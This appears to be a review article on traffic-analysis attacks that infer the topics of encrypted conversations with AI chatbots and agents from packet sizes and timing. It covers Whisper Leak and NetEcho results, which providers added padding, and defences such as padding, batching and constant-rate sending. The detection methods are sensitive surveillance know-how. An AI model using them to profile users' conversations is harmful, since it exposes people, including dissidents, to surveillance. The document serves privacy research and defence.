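Companies also use teams of agents that divide a job. In the second part of their benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues ran teams of two to five agents on 150 tasks in ten categories, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages the agents sent each other.

The program picked the right category 85 to 86 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. The abstract gives a figure of up to 90.7 percent, which doesn't appear in the results. When the observer saw only one agent's traffic, the program was right 67 percent of the time for teams in which all the agents talked to each other, and 78 percent for teams with a central planner. Accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when the program was trained on one kind of team and tested on the other. An outsider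 who doesn't know how a company organises its agents would face this problem.

These were closed-world tests with one small model, and the researchers captured the traffic on the test server itself, without the delays and noise of a real network.

Li and colleagues tested local agents on a wider range of work. They recorded 3,114 runs of 20 tasks, nearly all from public test collections, and used 13 programs to sort the runs into five broad scenarios without seeing the network addresses. The best program was 72.7 percent accurate and the worst 43.1 percent. The programs often confused checking scientific evidence with answering general questions, since an agent searches, reads and writes in both cases.

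The researchers also tested whether network traffic shows that someone is using an agent for hacking. All 13 detection programs were more than 90 percent accurate, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a program that labeled every run harmless would have scored 90.4 percent. Seven of the 13 missed more than half of the malicious runs. Attacks on a website were easy to spot because they produce unusual network activity. Four programs caught none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code, where the traffic looks much like that of ordinary programming.

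### Newer agents and follow-up questions

Most of these studies used agents that are now old. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reran two of the methods on four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, testing each agent with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tests used 500 standalone questions from StackExchange and 378 turns from longer conversations with simulated users.

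The method from Jeong and colleagues reached an F1-score of 0.73 on the separate questions but only 0.08 on the conversations. AgentPrint's accuracy was 43 percent on the questions and 16 percent on the conversations. Both methods would therefore be much less useful for following a real discussion. This may be because a follow-up question depends on earlier messages, so the sites visited for it reveal little by themselves.

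In this comparison, Liang and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had little reason to get the best results from the older ones. The scores also measure how well each method identified the broad category of a question, which AgentPrint was not built to do. Their own method requires control of a website that the agent visits, and *SkillWatermark* (2026) relies on a tampered add-on inside the agent, so neither is available to a network observer who only records traffic.

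*FP-Agent* (2026) and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) are about identifying AI agents that browse the web, rather than working out what someone has asked an agent to do. Among tests of the latter, those on Codex and Claude Code come closest to products in use in late 2026, but their tasks came from researchers' collections, not from customers.

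## Measurements of AI services in use

AI providers have changed how their services send answers several times since 2024, often because researchers warned them. The changes don't cover every product, since a company may protect its own chatbot but not the apps that other companies build on its models.

### The warnings of 2024

Cloudflare, one of the companies that started padding after Weiss and colleagues' warning, announced the change in March 2024. It put the padding in an extra field in every streamed message. Customers of its AI Gateway, which passes requests from their software to other AI providers, got the padding even if those providers had not added any.

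Cloudflare wrote that it had seen no malicious use of the method, and iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* later said much the same about Whisper Leak. Neither statement is very reassuring, because a network observer only records traffic, which leaves no trace on the AI provider's servers. In a December 2025 podcast interview, McDonald and Bar Or said that users also have no way to know whether somebody is storing their traffic.

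Also in 2024, Carlini and Nasr notified OpenAI and Anthropic of their results on timing. The fixes for token lengths did not stop this second leak, because padding changes the size of a message but not when it arrives.

Anthropic had not answered Weiss and colleagues, but its servers were already batching some tokens in 2024. McDonald and Bar Or later estimated about six tokens per message for Claude 3 Haiku. They suspect that Anthropic, Google and Alibaba batch tokens to send fewer messages or refresh the screen less often, not to protect privacy. If so, users get some protection by accident, and a company could remove it in a routine update without realizing that it was weakening security.

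### Whisper Leak and the fixes of 2025

McDonald and Bar Or began their research in January 2025, sent out warnings in June, and held back publication until November so that companies had time to respond. They write that they notified 28 AI providers. Since they tested 28 models on the servers of only 11 companies, the number may be a count of models, unless they also notified many companies whose services they hadn't tested. They were in touch with at least one such company, Meta, which they thank for its collaboration. Meta made the Llama models in their tests, but the models ran on servers belonging to Groq and Lambda.

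Four companies had introduced fixes by November. The table sets these beside the scores of the best detectors from before the fixes.

| Company running the models | Models tested | AUPRC before any fix | Fix reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 1.00 | September |
| xAI | 2 | 0.99–1.00 | August |
| OpenAI | 4 | 0.97–0.99 | August |
| Microsoft | 6 | 0.77–1.00 | October |
| Groq | 2 | 0.98–1.00 | None |
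| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.98–0.99 | None |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0.99 | None |
| Lambda | 2 | 0.98 | None |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.91 | None |
| Google | 3 | 0.82–0.84 | None |
| Amazon | 2 | 0.71–0.78 | None |

The companies without a reported fix include some of the most exposed and all of the least exposed, apart from one small Microsoft model. McDonald and Bar Or say that some companies declined to act, for various reasons, and that several never replied despite repeated attempts, but they don't name them. Particle News' *Microsoft details Whisper Leak that reveals AI chat topics* lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google and DeepSeek as lacking a fix, citing Microsoft's researchers. This is weak evidence, because Particle News collects other outlets' stories and neither the research paper nor Microsoft's announcement contains such a list. None of the four appears to have made a public statement about Whisper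 Leak. They may have refused to act, not replied, or thought that their existing batching was enough.

McDonald and Bar Or report no fix by Meta, but Meta could not have fixed the services they tested, because it doesn't run them. Anyone can host an openly available model, and whoever hosts it decides how to send its answers. Before the fixes, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 0.99 on DeepSeek's own servers and 1.00 on Microsoft's. Microsoft then added padding to the models it hosts, including those from other developers, so people who use R1 through Microsoft should have had this protection since October 2025. Nobody has reported the same for people who use it through DeepSeek.

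According to Microsoft's announcement of 7 November 2025, Microsoft countered the attack by copying the random text that OpenAI adds to streamed messages, and Mistral added a field that works similarly. The announcement doesn't explain what xAI changed. Microsoft's researchers tested their own company's fix and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk, although in their results padding weakened the signal without removing it. The same researchers had also published the original flaw.

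A fix doesn't protect traffic recorded before it. In the podcast interview, McDonald and Bar Or warned that an observer could store encrypted conversations now and analyse them later. The observer would also need example recordings from the same period, which nobody can collect once the service has changed. The privacy of a conversation from early 2025 therefore depends partly on whether an observer was collecting examples at the time.

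### Three ways to reach the same model

People can reach a commercial model in three ways. The simplest is a consumer app that the AI provider runs, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Second, a programmer can write software that sends questions directly to the provider's developer interface. Third, another company can make an app whose servers pass each user's question to the provider through that interface and return the answer. Many symptom checkers and contract tools work this way.

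*NetEcho* surveyed dozens of applications and sorted them into seven kinds of deployment. It judged one kind, the AI providers' own GPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots, to be fully protected because an observer saw only large packets. The researchers inspected the traffic but did not attack these chatbots.

For each of the other six kinds, they picked one example and tested whether a program could recognise the subject of a conversation. They used the sets of medical and legal questions described earlier. Each set had ten labels, so random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. The medical labels were apparently illnesses.

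| Kind of service | Protection found | Medical subject recognised | Legal subject recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots | Batching and padding | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | None | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's developer interface | One to three tokens per packet | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's developer interface | About two tokens per packet | 73% | 81% |
| Chatbot built on GPT | Batching, but only as far as the app's server | 92% | 89% |
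| Chatbot whose model supplier pads | Padding, but only as far as the app's server | 92% | 90% |
| Developer interface for a self-hosted model | Groups of tokens from speculative decoding | 87% | 86% |

DeepSeek's chatbot did worst of the six, and it was the only one that is a large AI provider's own consumer product. It sent one token per packet, and the packets arrived in bursts that also showed which tokens the model had produced together.

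OpenAI's developer interface leaked less information, and about 98 percent of its packets carried two tokens. When the researchers gave their program only the number of tokens that arrived together, it recognised 73 percent of DeepSeek's medical conversations but 11 percent of GPT-4o's, which is hardly better than guessing. They think OpenAI either uses more technical optimisations or deliberately arranges its packets to hide the pattern. Even so, the lengths alone were enough to reach 73 percent.

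These closed-world tests each used between a few hundred and about a thousand conversations, so the scores could be off by a few points. The researchers also worked out part of their traffic data from the text of the answers rather than from recorded packets.

The program remained accurate under some harder conditions. With 100 types of legal clause instead of ten, it identified the right type 92 percent of the time for the chatbot built on GPT and 80 percent of the time for GPT-4o's developer interface. When the researchers trained one program on the medical and legal questions together, errors rose by only half a percentage point. But the questions in both sets still followed a fixed pattern. The 98 percent figure shows what an observer might achieve against a diagnostic tool with a short list of possible answers, but it is weak evidence about a general chatbot, even DeepSeek's.

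*NetEcho* also groups the developer interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini into a single class that sends about two tokens at a time, but it tested only GPT-4o from that class. The class doesn't look uniform, since McDonald and Bar Or's estimates ranged from about one token per message for OpenAI to 18 or more for Gemini. The 73 percent figure may therefore not apply to Claude or Gemini. The two OpenAI figures also differ, perhaps because one counts tokens per packet and the other tokens per message, or because the researchers tested different models at different times.

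### Why padding can stop halfway

The most worrying result in the table is that the chatbot built on GPT leaked more than OpenAI's developer interface for the same model. A network observer could identify the medical subject 92 percent of the time with the chatbot, compared with 73 percent with the developer interface.

This happens because the answer crosses two separate encrypted connections. The first runs from the AI provider to the app maker's server, which decrypts the answer and removes any padding in the process. The server then sends the text to the user's phone or browser over the second connection, in whatever form the app maker has chosen. Chat pages built with common tools tend to send one token at a time so that the text appears smoothly. The tokens that OpenAI had sent in pairs therefore reached the user separately.

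An observer close to the user, such as a café, an employer or a household's internet provider, sees only the last connection, between the app maker and the user. The first connection usually runs between data centres, where none of these observers can record it. Padding the first connection helps against someone who taps traffic between companies, such as a state with access to a major cable, but not against the observers who know the customer's name.

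The same limit applies to Cloudflare's gateway. Cloudflare announced that its customers are protected, which is true of the messages the gateway sends to the customer's software. If that software is an app maker's server, the app maker still has to protect the connection from the server to its users. *NetEcho* imitated this arrangement by adding padding to a model on its own hardware and putting an ordinary chat page in front of it. The program still recognised the medical subject 92 percent of the time.

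This gap is a particular concern for health and legal apps. The researchers give Glass Health, which helps clinicians with diagnosis, and Harvey, which serves lawyers, as examples of apps built on another company's model. They tested neither, and the data these apps send to users may well differ from what the researchers' own chatbot sent. But like other specialised services, such apps are vulnerable because their names reveal the general subject and their users ask a narrower range of questions.

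App makers could pad the last stretch themselves. In late 2025, though, that meant changing how the chat page receives its text, and *NetEcho* found no built-in support for this in popular tools such as the website framework Next.js or the chatbot platform FastChat. Thousands of programs also expect a developer interface to send messages in a standard format, and *NetEcho* warns that adding an unfamiliar field for padding could break some of them. Cloudflare, however, added such a field for all its customers and says that none of them had to do anything.

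### OpenAI's option

OpenAI calls its version of padding "stream obfuscation". According to its documentation, the padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

The condition about trust is sensible, but whether it holds depends on where the application runs. If it runs on a server in a data centre, the user's internet provider can't see the connection to OpenAI, and turning the padding off adds little risk for the user. If it runs on the user's own laptop, as a coding assistant or local agent may, the connection goes through the café's router or the household's internet provider, and the developer can't know which networks people will use. Either way, the user normally can't tell whether the padding is on.

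The option is on by default, which matters because most developers never change settings of this kind. async-openai, a programming library for using OpenAI's models, omits the setting from a request unless the developer chooses a value because, according to a note in its code, some services that imitate OpenAI's interface reject requests containing fields they don't recognise. One such service comes from the chip company NVIDIA. When a request without the setting goes to OpenAI, the default applies and the padding stays on. Services that imitate the interface may not offer padding at all.

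### Two accounts from the same autumn

*NetEcho* and *Whisper Leak* seem to contradict each other. *NetEcho*, from the end of October 2025, describes developer interfaces other than Cloudflare's as unpadded. *Whisper Leak*, published about a week later, reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in August.

The dates explain most of this. McDonald and Bar Or cite an update to one of OpenAI's software libraries as evidence of the fix. The same update added support for GPT-5, and they consulted it on 12 September 2025, so the option existed by then. *NetEcho* doesn't say when its researchers recorded the traffic. Their description of OpenAI's developer interface fits the period before August, and collecting thousands of conversations, running the attack and writing it up would easily take a few months.

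Another possible explanation is that the researchers missed padding that was there. They worked out some of the traffic data from the text of the answers, and random characters in a separate field don't appear in that text. Under either explanation, OpenAI's developer interface had padding by the time *NetEcho* appeared, and the survey's description of it was out of date.

The timing is tighter for Microsoft, whose fix came in October. The two sources don't conflict on DeepSeek, because neither reports a fix. They also agree about apps made by other companies, since a fix at OpenAI or Microsoft protects the connection to the app maker's server, and *NetEcho* found the weakness in the connection between that server and the user.

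Particle News lists Anthropic and Google as having no fix, while *NetEcho* counts the Claude and Gemini chatbots as fully protected. These statements can both be true, because Whisper Leak tested developer interfaces and *NetEcho* assessed the consumer apps. Someone who typed a question into the Claude app in late 2025 was probably better protected than someone who used the same model through a small company's app.

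Neither study reports a score for OpenAI's developer interface with padding switched on, so the high scores in both are weak evidence about OpenAI today.

### The state of the evidence in 2026

Very little has come out since then about particular companies. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, DeepSeek and Meta don't appear to have announced any change in response to Whisper Leak during 2026. They may still have made changes, since AI providers often alter how they send answers without saying so. Anthropic, for example, had evidently added padding to the Claude chatbot before *NetEcho*'s survey, and the paper cites no announcement of it.

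*SkillWatermark*, from August 2026, states that padding and batching have made the method of Weiss and colleagues ineffective. This is probably right for the GPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots, which no longer reveal the length of each token. But the paper, which proposes a different method, makes the claim in passing and does not test it. The claim is also too broad, unless every app that was sending its users one token at a time has changed within a year.

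The September 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues does not settle the matter, because it contains no traffic from commercial services.

The latest published measurements of commercial services are more than a year old, but they still help identify which services to examine. DeepSeek's chatbot had no protection when researchers last examined it, and nobody has reported a change. For health and legal apps built on another company's model, the public evidence comes only from a few chatbots that researchers set up themselves. There appear to be no published measurements of what the best-known apps send to their users.

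## Defences: theory, tests and costs

If every chatbot answer produced the same number of messages, with the same sizes and the same intervals between them, a network observer would learn only that someone had asked a question, and when, whatever detector they used. Any scheme with less overhead leaves some difference between answers, and nobody can be sure how much an observer with a better detector could learn from it.

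### Two answers, sent six ways

Suppose a symptom checker gives one of two answers. For simplicity, each word is one token, and the sizes in the table include only letters, not spaces or the fixed wrapping around every message.

| How the server sends the answer | "You probably have a cold" | "This could be a serious infection" | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 3, 8, 4, 1, 4 | 4, 5, 2, 1, 7, 9 | None |
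| Each token padded to 10 letters | 10, five times | 10, six times | 2.1 to 2.5 times the data |
| Each token plus 0 to 9 random letters | For example 9, 10, 4, 8, 11 | For example 6, 13, 2, 7, 12, 10 | About twice the data |
| Three tokens per message | 15, 5 | 11, 17 | A wait for each group to fill |
| Whole answer at once | 20 | 28 | A wait for the whole answer |
| Always ten messages of 10 letters, at fixed times | 10, ten times | 10, ten times | 3.6 to 5 times the data, and some delay |

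Padding every token to the same size hides word lengths, but the observer can still count the messages and time them. Batching leaves the observer fewer measurements, but they still differ between the two answers. Sending the whole answer at once still reveals its total size and how long the user waited, which also indicates length. Only the ten-message scheme makes the two answers look identical to the observer, and it works only if every possible answer fits into ten messages.

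Random padding hides the length of each token, but an observer can still estimate the length of a long answer because the random amounts largely average out. In the example, the server adds 4.5 letters to each token on average. Over 300 tokens that comes to about 1,350 letters, and the total will usually be within 100 letters of that figure. The observer can subtract 1,350 from the padded length to get a good estimate of the length of the real text.

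### What a guarantee costs

Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, worked out the least data that any defence must send to reach a given level of protection. They studied websites, but the reasoning also fits answers. A defence can sort items into groups and pad everything in a group to the size of its largest member. The observer can then recognise the group but has to guess within it. If n items are equally common and there are k groups, the best possible observer is right in a share of cases equal to

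k / n

Suppose a service has four answers of 100, 200, 900 and 1,000 tokens. If it pads them all to 1,000 tokens, it sends 4,000 tokens' worth of data instead of 2,200, or 82 percent more, and an observer guesses the answer correctly one time in four. If it instead pads the 100-token answer to 200 and the 900-token answer to 1,000, it sends only 9 percent more data, but the observer is right half the time. Padding adds little data when it only has to hide differences between answers of similar length.

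The figure k / n is an average, so it can hide answers that are easy to recognise. If the service uses three groups and pads only the 900-token answer, to 1,000 tokens, the 100-token and 200-token answers are each alone in a group, and the observer recognises them every time. Cai and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which every item must be hard to recognise, but they report the average because earlier studies did. The stricter standard is the relevant one for someone with one dangerous question.

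The Tamaraw defence sends 750-byte packets at fixed intervals and adds dummy packets until the total reaches a multiple of a chosen number, so an observer learns only which multiple it reached. In a closed world of 800 websites, Tamaraw limited the best possible observer to 3.4 percent accuracy with 199 percent more data, and to 0.4 percent with 687 percent more. Ordinary Tor traffic, which uses about 25 percent more data than an unprotected connection, allowed 77.5 percent accuracy.

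These limits are more reliable than the usual test results. Cai and colleagues calculated them for an imaginary observer who can separate two sites whenever their traffic differs at all, so a better detector cannot break them. Even at its lower-overhead setting, Tamaraw still added 31 times as much data as their calculation showed to be necessary. Later researchers have tried to reduce this excess. *Lightening the Load* (2025) describes a version that adapts to clusters of similar pages and uses less data for the same delay. Its proven limit on an observer's average accuracy ranges from about 75 percent at loose settings to under 17 percent at strict ones.

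Protecting chatbots this way should take less bandwidth than protecting websites, because text is small. Suppose a server put each token in its own 300-byte message, sent the messages at a steady pace, and rounded the number of messages up to the next multiple of 500. A 600-token answer would take 1,000 messages, or 300 kilobytes, which is less than most web pages. The dummy messages would come after the real text, so the reader wouldn't have to wait for them. No published study appears to have tested a scheme like this on a commercial chatbot.

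### A limit on what traffic can prove

A defence can also let traffic vary while limiting how much an observer can infer from it. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) does this with differential privacy, a mathematical standard first developed for publishing statistics from databases without exposing the people in them.

In plain words, differential privacy requires that whatever the observer sees would have been almost as likely if the private data had been slightly different. For two similar streams of data, A and B, and any set of traffic patterns R that an observer might record, the rule is

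P(R if the user received A) ≤ e^ε × P(R if the user received B) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) measures the loss of privacy, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0, the two streams look the same apart from that allowance. If ε is 1, any recorded pattern is at most about 2.7 times as likely under one stream as under the other, so the recording is weak evidence of which stream it came from. If ε is 200, the limit is an 87-digit number, which is too large to guarantee any useful privacy.

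NetShaper collects outgoing data in a queue. At regular intervals it measures the queue, adds or subtracts a random amount, and sends that many bytes, using dummy bytes if the queue is too short and leaving any excess data to wait. Both ends of the connection need the software, which can run in a company's internet gateway, for example. An observer between them sees only the randomised amounts.

The guarantee weakens as a stream gets longer, because every interval gives the observer a little more evidence. With ε at 1 for each five-second window, Sabzi and colleagues calculate a total of 8.9 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour-long one. The loss of privacy would be smaller for a short chatbot answer than for a film, but it would add up over a month of one person's conversations.

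In tests with 40 videos, a new detector built by the researchers recognised 99 percent of the videos without any defence. It failed when NetShaper was running, even at values of ε up to about 1,000. The researchers say that even an ε of 200 is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Setting ε to 1 required random amounts about 60 times larger than setting it near 200. Small random amounts therefore defeat existing detectors, but a guarantee against future ones requires much larger amounts.

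The same experiments show that such a verdict can change with a better detector. An older detector recognised 61 percent of unprotected videos in a set of 40, but only 1 percent in a set of 100. The new detector stayed above 99 percent in both tests, so someone who had tested with only the older one could have wrongly concluded that a large video library was safe.

Sabzi and colleagues tested NetShaper on video and the pages of a medical website, not on chatbots. In those tests it added about a thousandth as much data as constant-rate sending, but the comparison favoured NetShaper because constant-rate sending ran all the time at the peak load for 1,000 users.

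### How web defences fared

The standards for encrypted connections have long allowed software to add padding, which seemed to be enough for years but does not reliably hide which website someone is visiting. In one early study, padding every packet to the maximum size cut a detector's accuracy from 98 to 7 percent. *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) later tested nine such defences against seven detectors. The best detectors still picked the correct website out of 128 more than 80 percent of the time against all nine defences.

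The defences failed because they hid the size of each packet but not the total amount of data. A detector that used only the total sent in each direction could tell two websites apart 98 percent of the time, and picked the right one out of 128 in 41 percent of cases. Adding more padding did not help much. Random padding of up to 255 bytes increased traffic by 7 to 9 percent, and padding every packet to its maximum size increased it by 58 to 81 percent, but both failed.

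Dyer and colleagues then built a deliberately wasteful scheme, BuFLO, which sends packets of one size at a constant rate for a minimum time. It cut attack accuracy to 5 percent when it added more than 400 percent extra data. When pages took longer than the minimum time, observers could again detect their length, and accuracy rose to 27 percent. Tamaraw was an attempt to fix this flaw.

Tor's developers wanted a defence that would not slow users down. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) rejected constant-rate schemes for Tor because pages took two to three times as long to load. It proposed WTF-PAD, which puts dummy packets into the gaps in real traffic without delaying the real packets. WTF-PAD worked against the detectors of its day, but three years later Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network built by Sirinam and Juarez, defeated it.

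FRONT, published in 2020, also adds random dummy packets without delaying real ones. Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* that an observer can overcome this randomness by training a detector on many examples of protected traffic. They also cite a study in which FRONT did nothing to hide which video someone was watching.

*The One-Page Setting* argues that the usual tests make defences look stronger than they are, because the observer has to choose among many pages. An observer who cares about only one page has an easier job, and in tests of that kind FRONT and even Tamaraw failed. This is consistent with Tamaraw's guarantee, which holds only on average. The result matters for chatbots because someone looking for one forbidden topic is in the same position. Walkie-Talkie, a 2017 scheme that makes pages look alike in pairs, has lower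 overhead, with about 31 percent more data and 34 percent more delay according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026). However, pairing can at best reduce the observer to a 50 percent chance of guessing the right page.

Two defences have reached ordinary users. The Tor Project's *Sponsor2 2019 outcomes* describes a framework for adding dummy traffic and defences that Tor put on its live network. These defences disguise the kind of connection a user has opened inside Tor, such as one to a hidden service, but not which website the user is visiting. Pulls and colleagues write that researchers can still recognise the connections.

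The other is DAITA, an optional feature of the Mullvad VPN. According to Mullvad's *DAITA*, it keeps packet sizes constant and adds random background traffic between the user and the VPN server. Pulls and colleagues, who developed the technology, give each connection its own randomly generated pattern of dummy packets and delays, so that an observer can't train on examples of the exact pattern in use. Mullvad's *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms* announced this variation together with a large cut in extra traffic. By the time of the 2026 paper, DAITA had been running for a year and had thousands of daily users. The published tests are closed-world simulations, so they are better evidence of how DAITA compares with other defences than of how safe its users are.

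### Testing defences on chatbots

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences against their detectors of conversations about money laundering. The table gives the results they chose for their summary, all for GPT-4o mini, which leaked a lot and was hard to defend.

| Defence | Host | AUPRC without | AUPRC with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 0.975 | 0.929 | Slightly larger messages |
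| Five tokens per message | OpenAI | 0.982 | 0.948 | Text arrives in small jumps |
| Dummy packets at random intervals | OpenAI | 0.981 | 0.933 | Two to three times the traffic |

Only the padding test used a real defence, comparing traffic recorded with the feature on and off. For the other two tests, McDonald and Bar Or altered recordings they already had.

Dummy packets helped some other models more, cutting a size-based detector's score from 0.90 to 0.72 for Grok 3 mini and from 0.88 to 0.71 for DeepSeek's R1 on Microsoft's servers. They didn't help Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score went from 0.81 to 0.82. In the simulations, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models. GPT-4o mini was an exception, and nobody knows why. On real services, however, Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message and still scored 0.99.

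McDonald and Bar Or prefer dummy packets over a constant sending rate because dummy packets don't delay the text, and they think AI providers can spare bandwidth more easily than speed or computing power. They tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well padding and batching would work together.

### Is the remaining risk practical?

The defences achieved little, judging by the scores. A detector that had learned nothing would score about 0.46 in the main Whisper Leak tests, so a fall from 0.975 to 0.929 is less than a tenth of the way to that baseline. Yet McDonald and Bar Or judged that, with random padding, the attack would "likely no longer present a practical risk" with current techniques.

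The paper doesn't give a calculation, but its other results suggest one. In the main tests, the best detector for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers had an AUPRC of 0.93 without padding, close to the score with padding. At 20 percent recall and a ratio of 10,000 to 1, only 1.5 percent of its flags were right. A small drop in AUPRC can therefore turn a detector that looked nearly perfect into one that mostly flags the wrong people. The comparison is rough, because the padding test used new recordings in which the same model leaked more even before padding was added.

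The judgement depends heavily on the topic being rare. If there were 100 other conversations for each one on the topic, about 60 percent of the flags would be right at the same error rate.

Better experiments could settle much of this. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding with one kind of detector, LightGBM, although other kinds did better on many language models. They also found that detectors improved with more training data, but didn't repeat that experiment on padded traffic. A convincing test would train several kinds of detector on a large collection of padded conversations, then count false alarms among a few hundred thousand conversations on other subjects. It would include long conversations, and several from the same person, because an observer who sees many exchanges may be able to identify a topic that padding would hide in a single one.

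McDonald and Bar Or suspect that timing, which padding does not change, explains part of the remaining leakage. Pouryousef and colleagues gave their program 168 statistics about each exchange, so a defence that obscures one kind of clue leaves the program many others.

### Sending at a steady pace

Carlini and Nasr propose a simple defence against timing leaks, in which the server sends one token at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and holds the rest.

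They calculated the extra traffic and delay from the speed of real answers. Sending a message every 10 milliseconds would cause no delay the user could notice, but the empty messages would add between 50 and 300 percent to the traffic. With a message every 80 milliseconds, at least nine in ten would carry real text, the extra traffic would be under 10 percent, and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds late. Constant-rate sending has much less overhead here than on the web because a chatbot's tokens arrive at fairly regular intervals, whereas a web page comes in bursts.

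Those figures reflect the speed of GPT-4o in 2024. Sending one token every 80 milliseconds delivers 12.5 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer takes 24 seconds. A service that can generate 100 tokens a second could deliver the same answer in three seconds. AI providers compete on speed, and each new model would need a new interval.

Carlini and Nasr say that sending tokens at a constant rate completely stops their attacks. This holds for attacks that use only the rhythm of an answer. The stream still ends when the answer does, so an observer can see the answer's length unless the server keeps sending empty messages. The tokens also still differ in size unless the server pads them.

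Defences designed for language models in 2026 have mostly targeted observers other than those recording network traffic. *Mirage* (November 2026) deals with services that save work by reusing what they computed for earlier, similar questions. Another customer could notice that an answer started unusually quickly and conclude that somebody had recently asked something similar. Mirage delays the start of these quick answers so that they look like ordinary ones. Versions tested with shorter delays left differences that a customer could still exploit. Mirage delays the whole answer without changing the intervals between tokens, so it would not hide their rhythm from someone recording the traffic.

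### What users can do themselves

Users have no control over how a chatbot sends its answers, but they can change who can observe the traffic, although most of the options replace one observer with another.

| Option | Observer it removes | Observer it adds | What someone near the user can still record |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Café or internet provider, as far as the chatbot's name goes | VPN operator, and anyone watching its servers | Size and timing of everything in the tunnel |
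| Tor | The same, and no single relay knows both user and destination | Exit relay, which sees the destination but not the user | That the person uses Tor, and the rhythm of the traffic |
| Relay that separates identity from content | AI provider, as far as the user's network address goes | Relay operator, who sees the address but not the text | Size and timing of messages to and from the relay |
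| Model on the user's own device | Everyone on the network, and the AI provider | Anyone who can get into the device | Nothing, if the model stays offline |
| Streaming turned off | None | None | Length of the answer and the time it took |

A VPN hides the name of the service, which is useful for someone whose employer or internet provider shouldn't know they use a chatbot. It doesn't hide traffic patterns. Dyer and colleagues studied people browsing through an encrypted tunnel, as a VPN user does, and found that nine defences failed. A tunnel also mixes the chat with the device's other traffic, which makes an observer's work harder, but this gives little benefit to someone who has only the chatbot open.

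A VPN operator can see what the internet provider would otherwise see, and often has the customer's payment details too. A feature like DAITA disguises traffic only between the customer and the VPN server. The chatbot's answers travel to that server without this disguise, although an observer on that side would have to work out which customer they belonged to. A state that can record traffic on both sides of the server might do this by matching the timing, which Carlini and Nasr mention as an established kind of traffic analysis.

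Disguised traffic can also attract attention. *CenShaper* (2026), a study of tools for getting round censorship, warns that censors can pick out and block randomised traffic because it looks unlike ordinary traffic. Imitating ordinary traffic avoids that problem but also fails by itself, and the study suggests combining the two. Where a state punishes VPN use, being noticed may be worse for users than having someone guess the topic of their conversation.

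Tor should protect a chat better than a plain VPN, because its fixed-size cells hide the length of each short streamed message. The number and timing of the cells remain visible. Since the chatbot experiments recorded ordinary connections, nobody knows how far their scores would fall over Tor. Tor also doesn't hide a user's identity from the AI provider if they sign in under their own name.

A relay addresses a different risk by separating the user's identity from their question. The user's device encrypts the question so that only the AI provider can read it, then sends it through another company, which removes the user's address before passing it on. Neither company alone has both the user's address and the question, but they can link the two if they share their records. The relay also doesn't hide the size or timing of messages between the user and the relay, unless one of the companies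 adds padding there.

Running a model on the device is the only option in the table that reveals nothing to a network observer, provided the model answers without browsing the web. The model has to be small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Anyone who seizes the device may find the conversations stored there, and other software on it may be able to spy on the model while it runs. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) is about reconstructing a local model's output from the traces it leaves in the computer's cache, a small store of recently used data.

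Turning streaming off removes the long series of sizes and intervals that the strongest detectors depend on. An observer can still see one length and one waiting time, which matter mainly for specialised services with few possible replies. Developers who connect their software to a model can request complete answers. People using an AI provider's own app usually have no such setting, and with streaming off they would see nothing until the answer was finished.

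## Documents on surveillance and the risk to dissidents

A state needs recordings of people's traffic before it can detect the topics of their AI conversations. Laws, leaked files and investigations by rights groups show that several states already have equipment on the networks that could make these recordings. But these states seem to keep mostly records that are less detailed than a detector needs.

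### What states already record

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government order an internet provider to keep internet connection records. According to *Internet Connection Records*, a UK government factsheet on the bill that became the Act, these records show which services a customer connected to, such as a website or a messaging app, but not every page they opened or what they did there. The government's *Operational Case for the Retention of Internet Connection Records* proposed keeping the records for up to 12 months. A ChatGPT user's record would show the connection to ChatGPT but nothing about the question they asked. The records as described don't list individual packets, so a topic detector couldn't work from them.

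It is unclear how far Britain has got in keeping these records. In July 2019 a judicial commissioner, who reviews surveillance requests, approved the first order to keep them, but only for a trial. WIRED's *The UK's Secretive Web Surveillance Program Is Ramping Up* reported that little was known about how the authorities were developing or using the records.

Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) summarises a year-long investigation that traced surveillance equipment through trade databases and leaked files. Pakistan's telecoms regulator makes phone and internet companies install the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), which the armed forces and the intelligence service can use. An officer who enters a phone number can get the person's location, calls and text messages. The officer can also see the content of unencrypted web pages the person visited, but for encrypted pages can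 see only which site it was. Amnesty International says that LIMS lets the government spy on more than four million people at a time, and that the authorities often ignore the legal requirement for a warrant.

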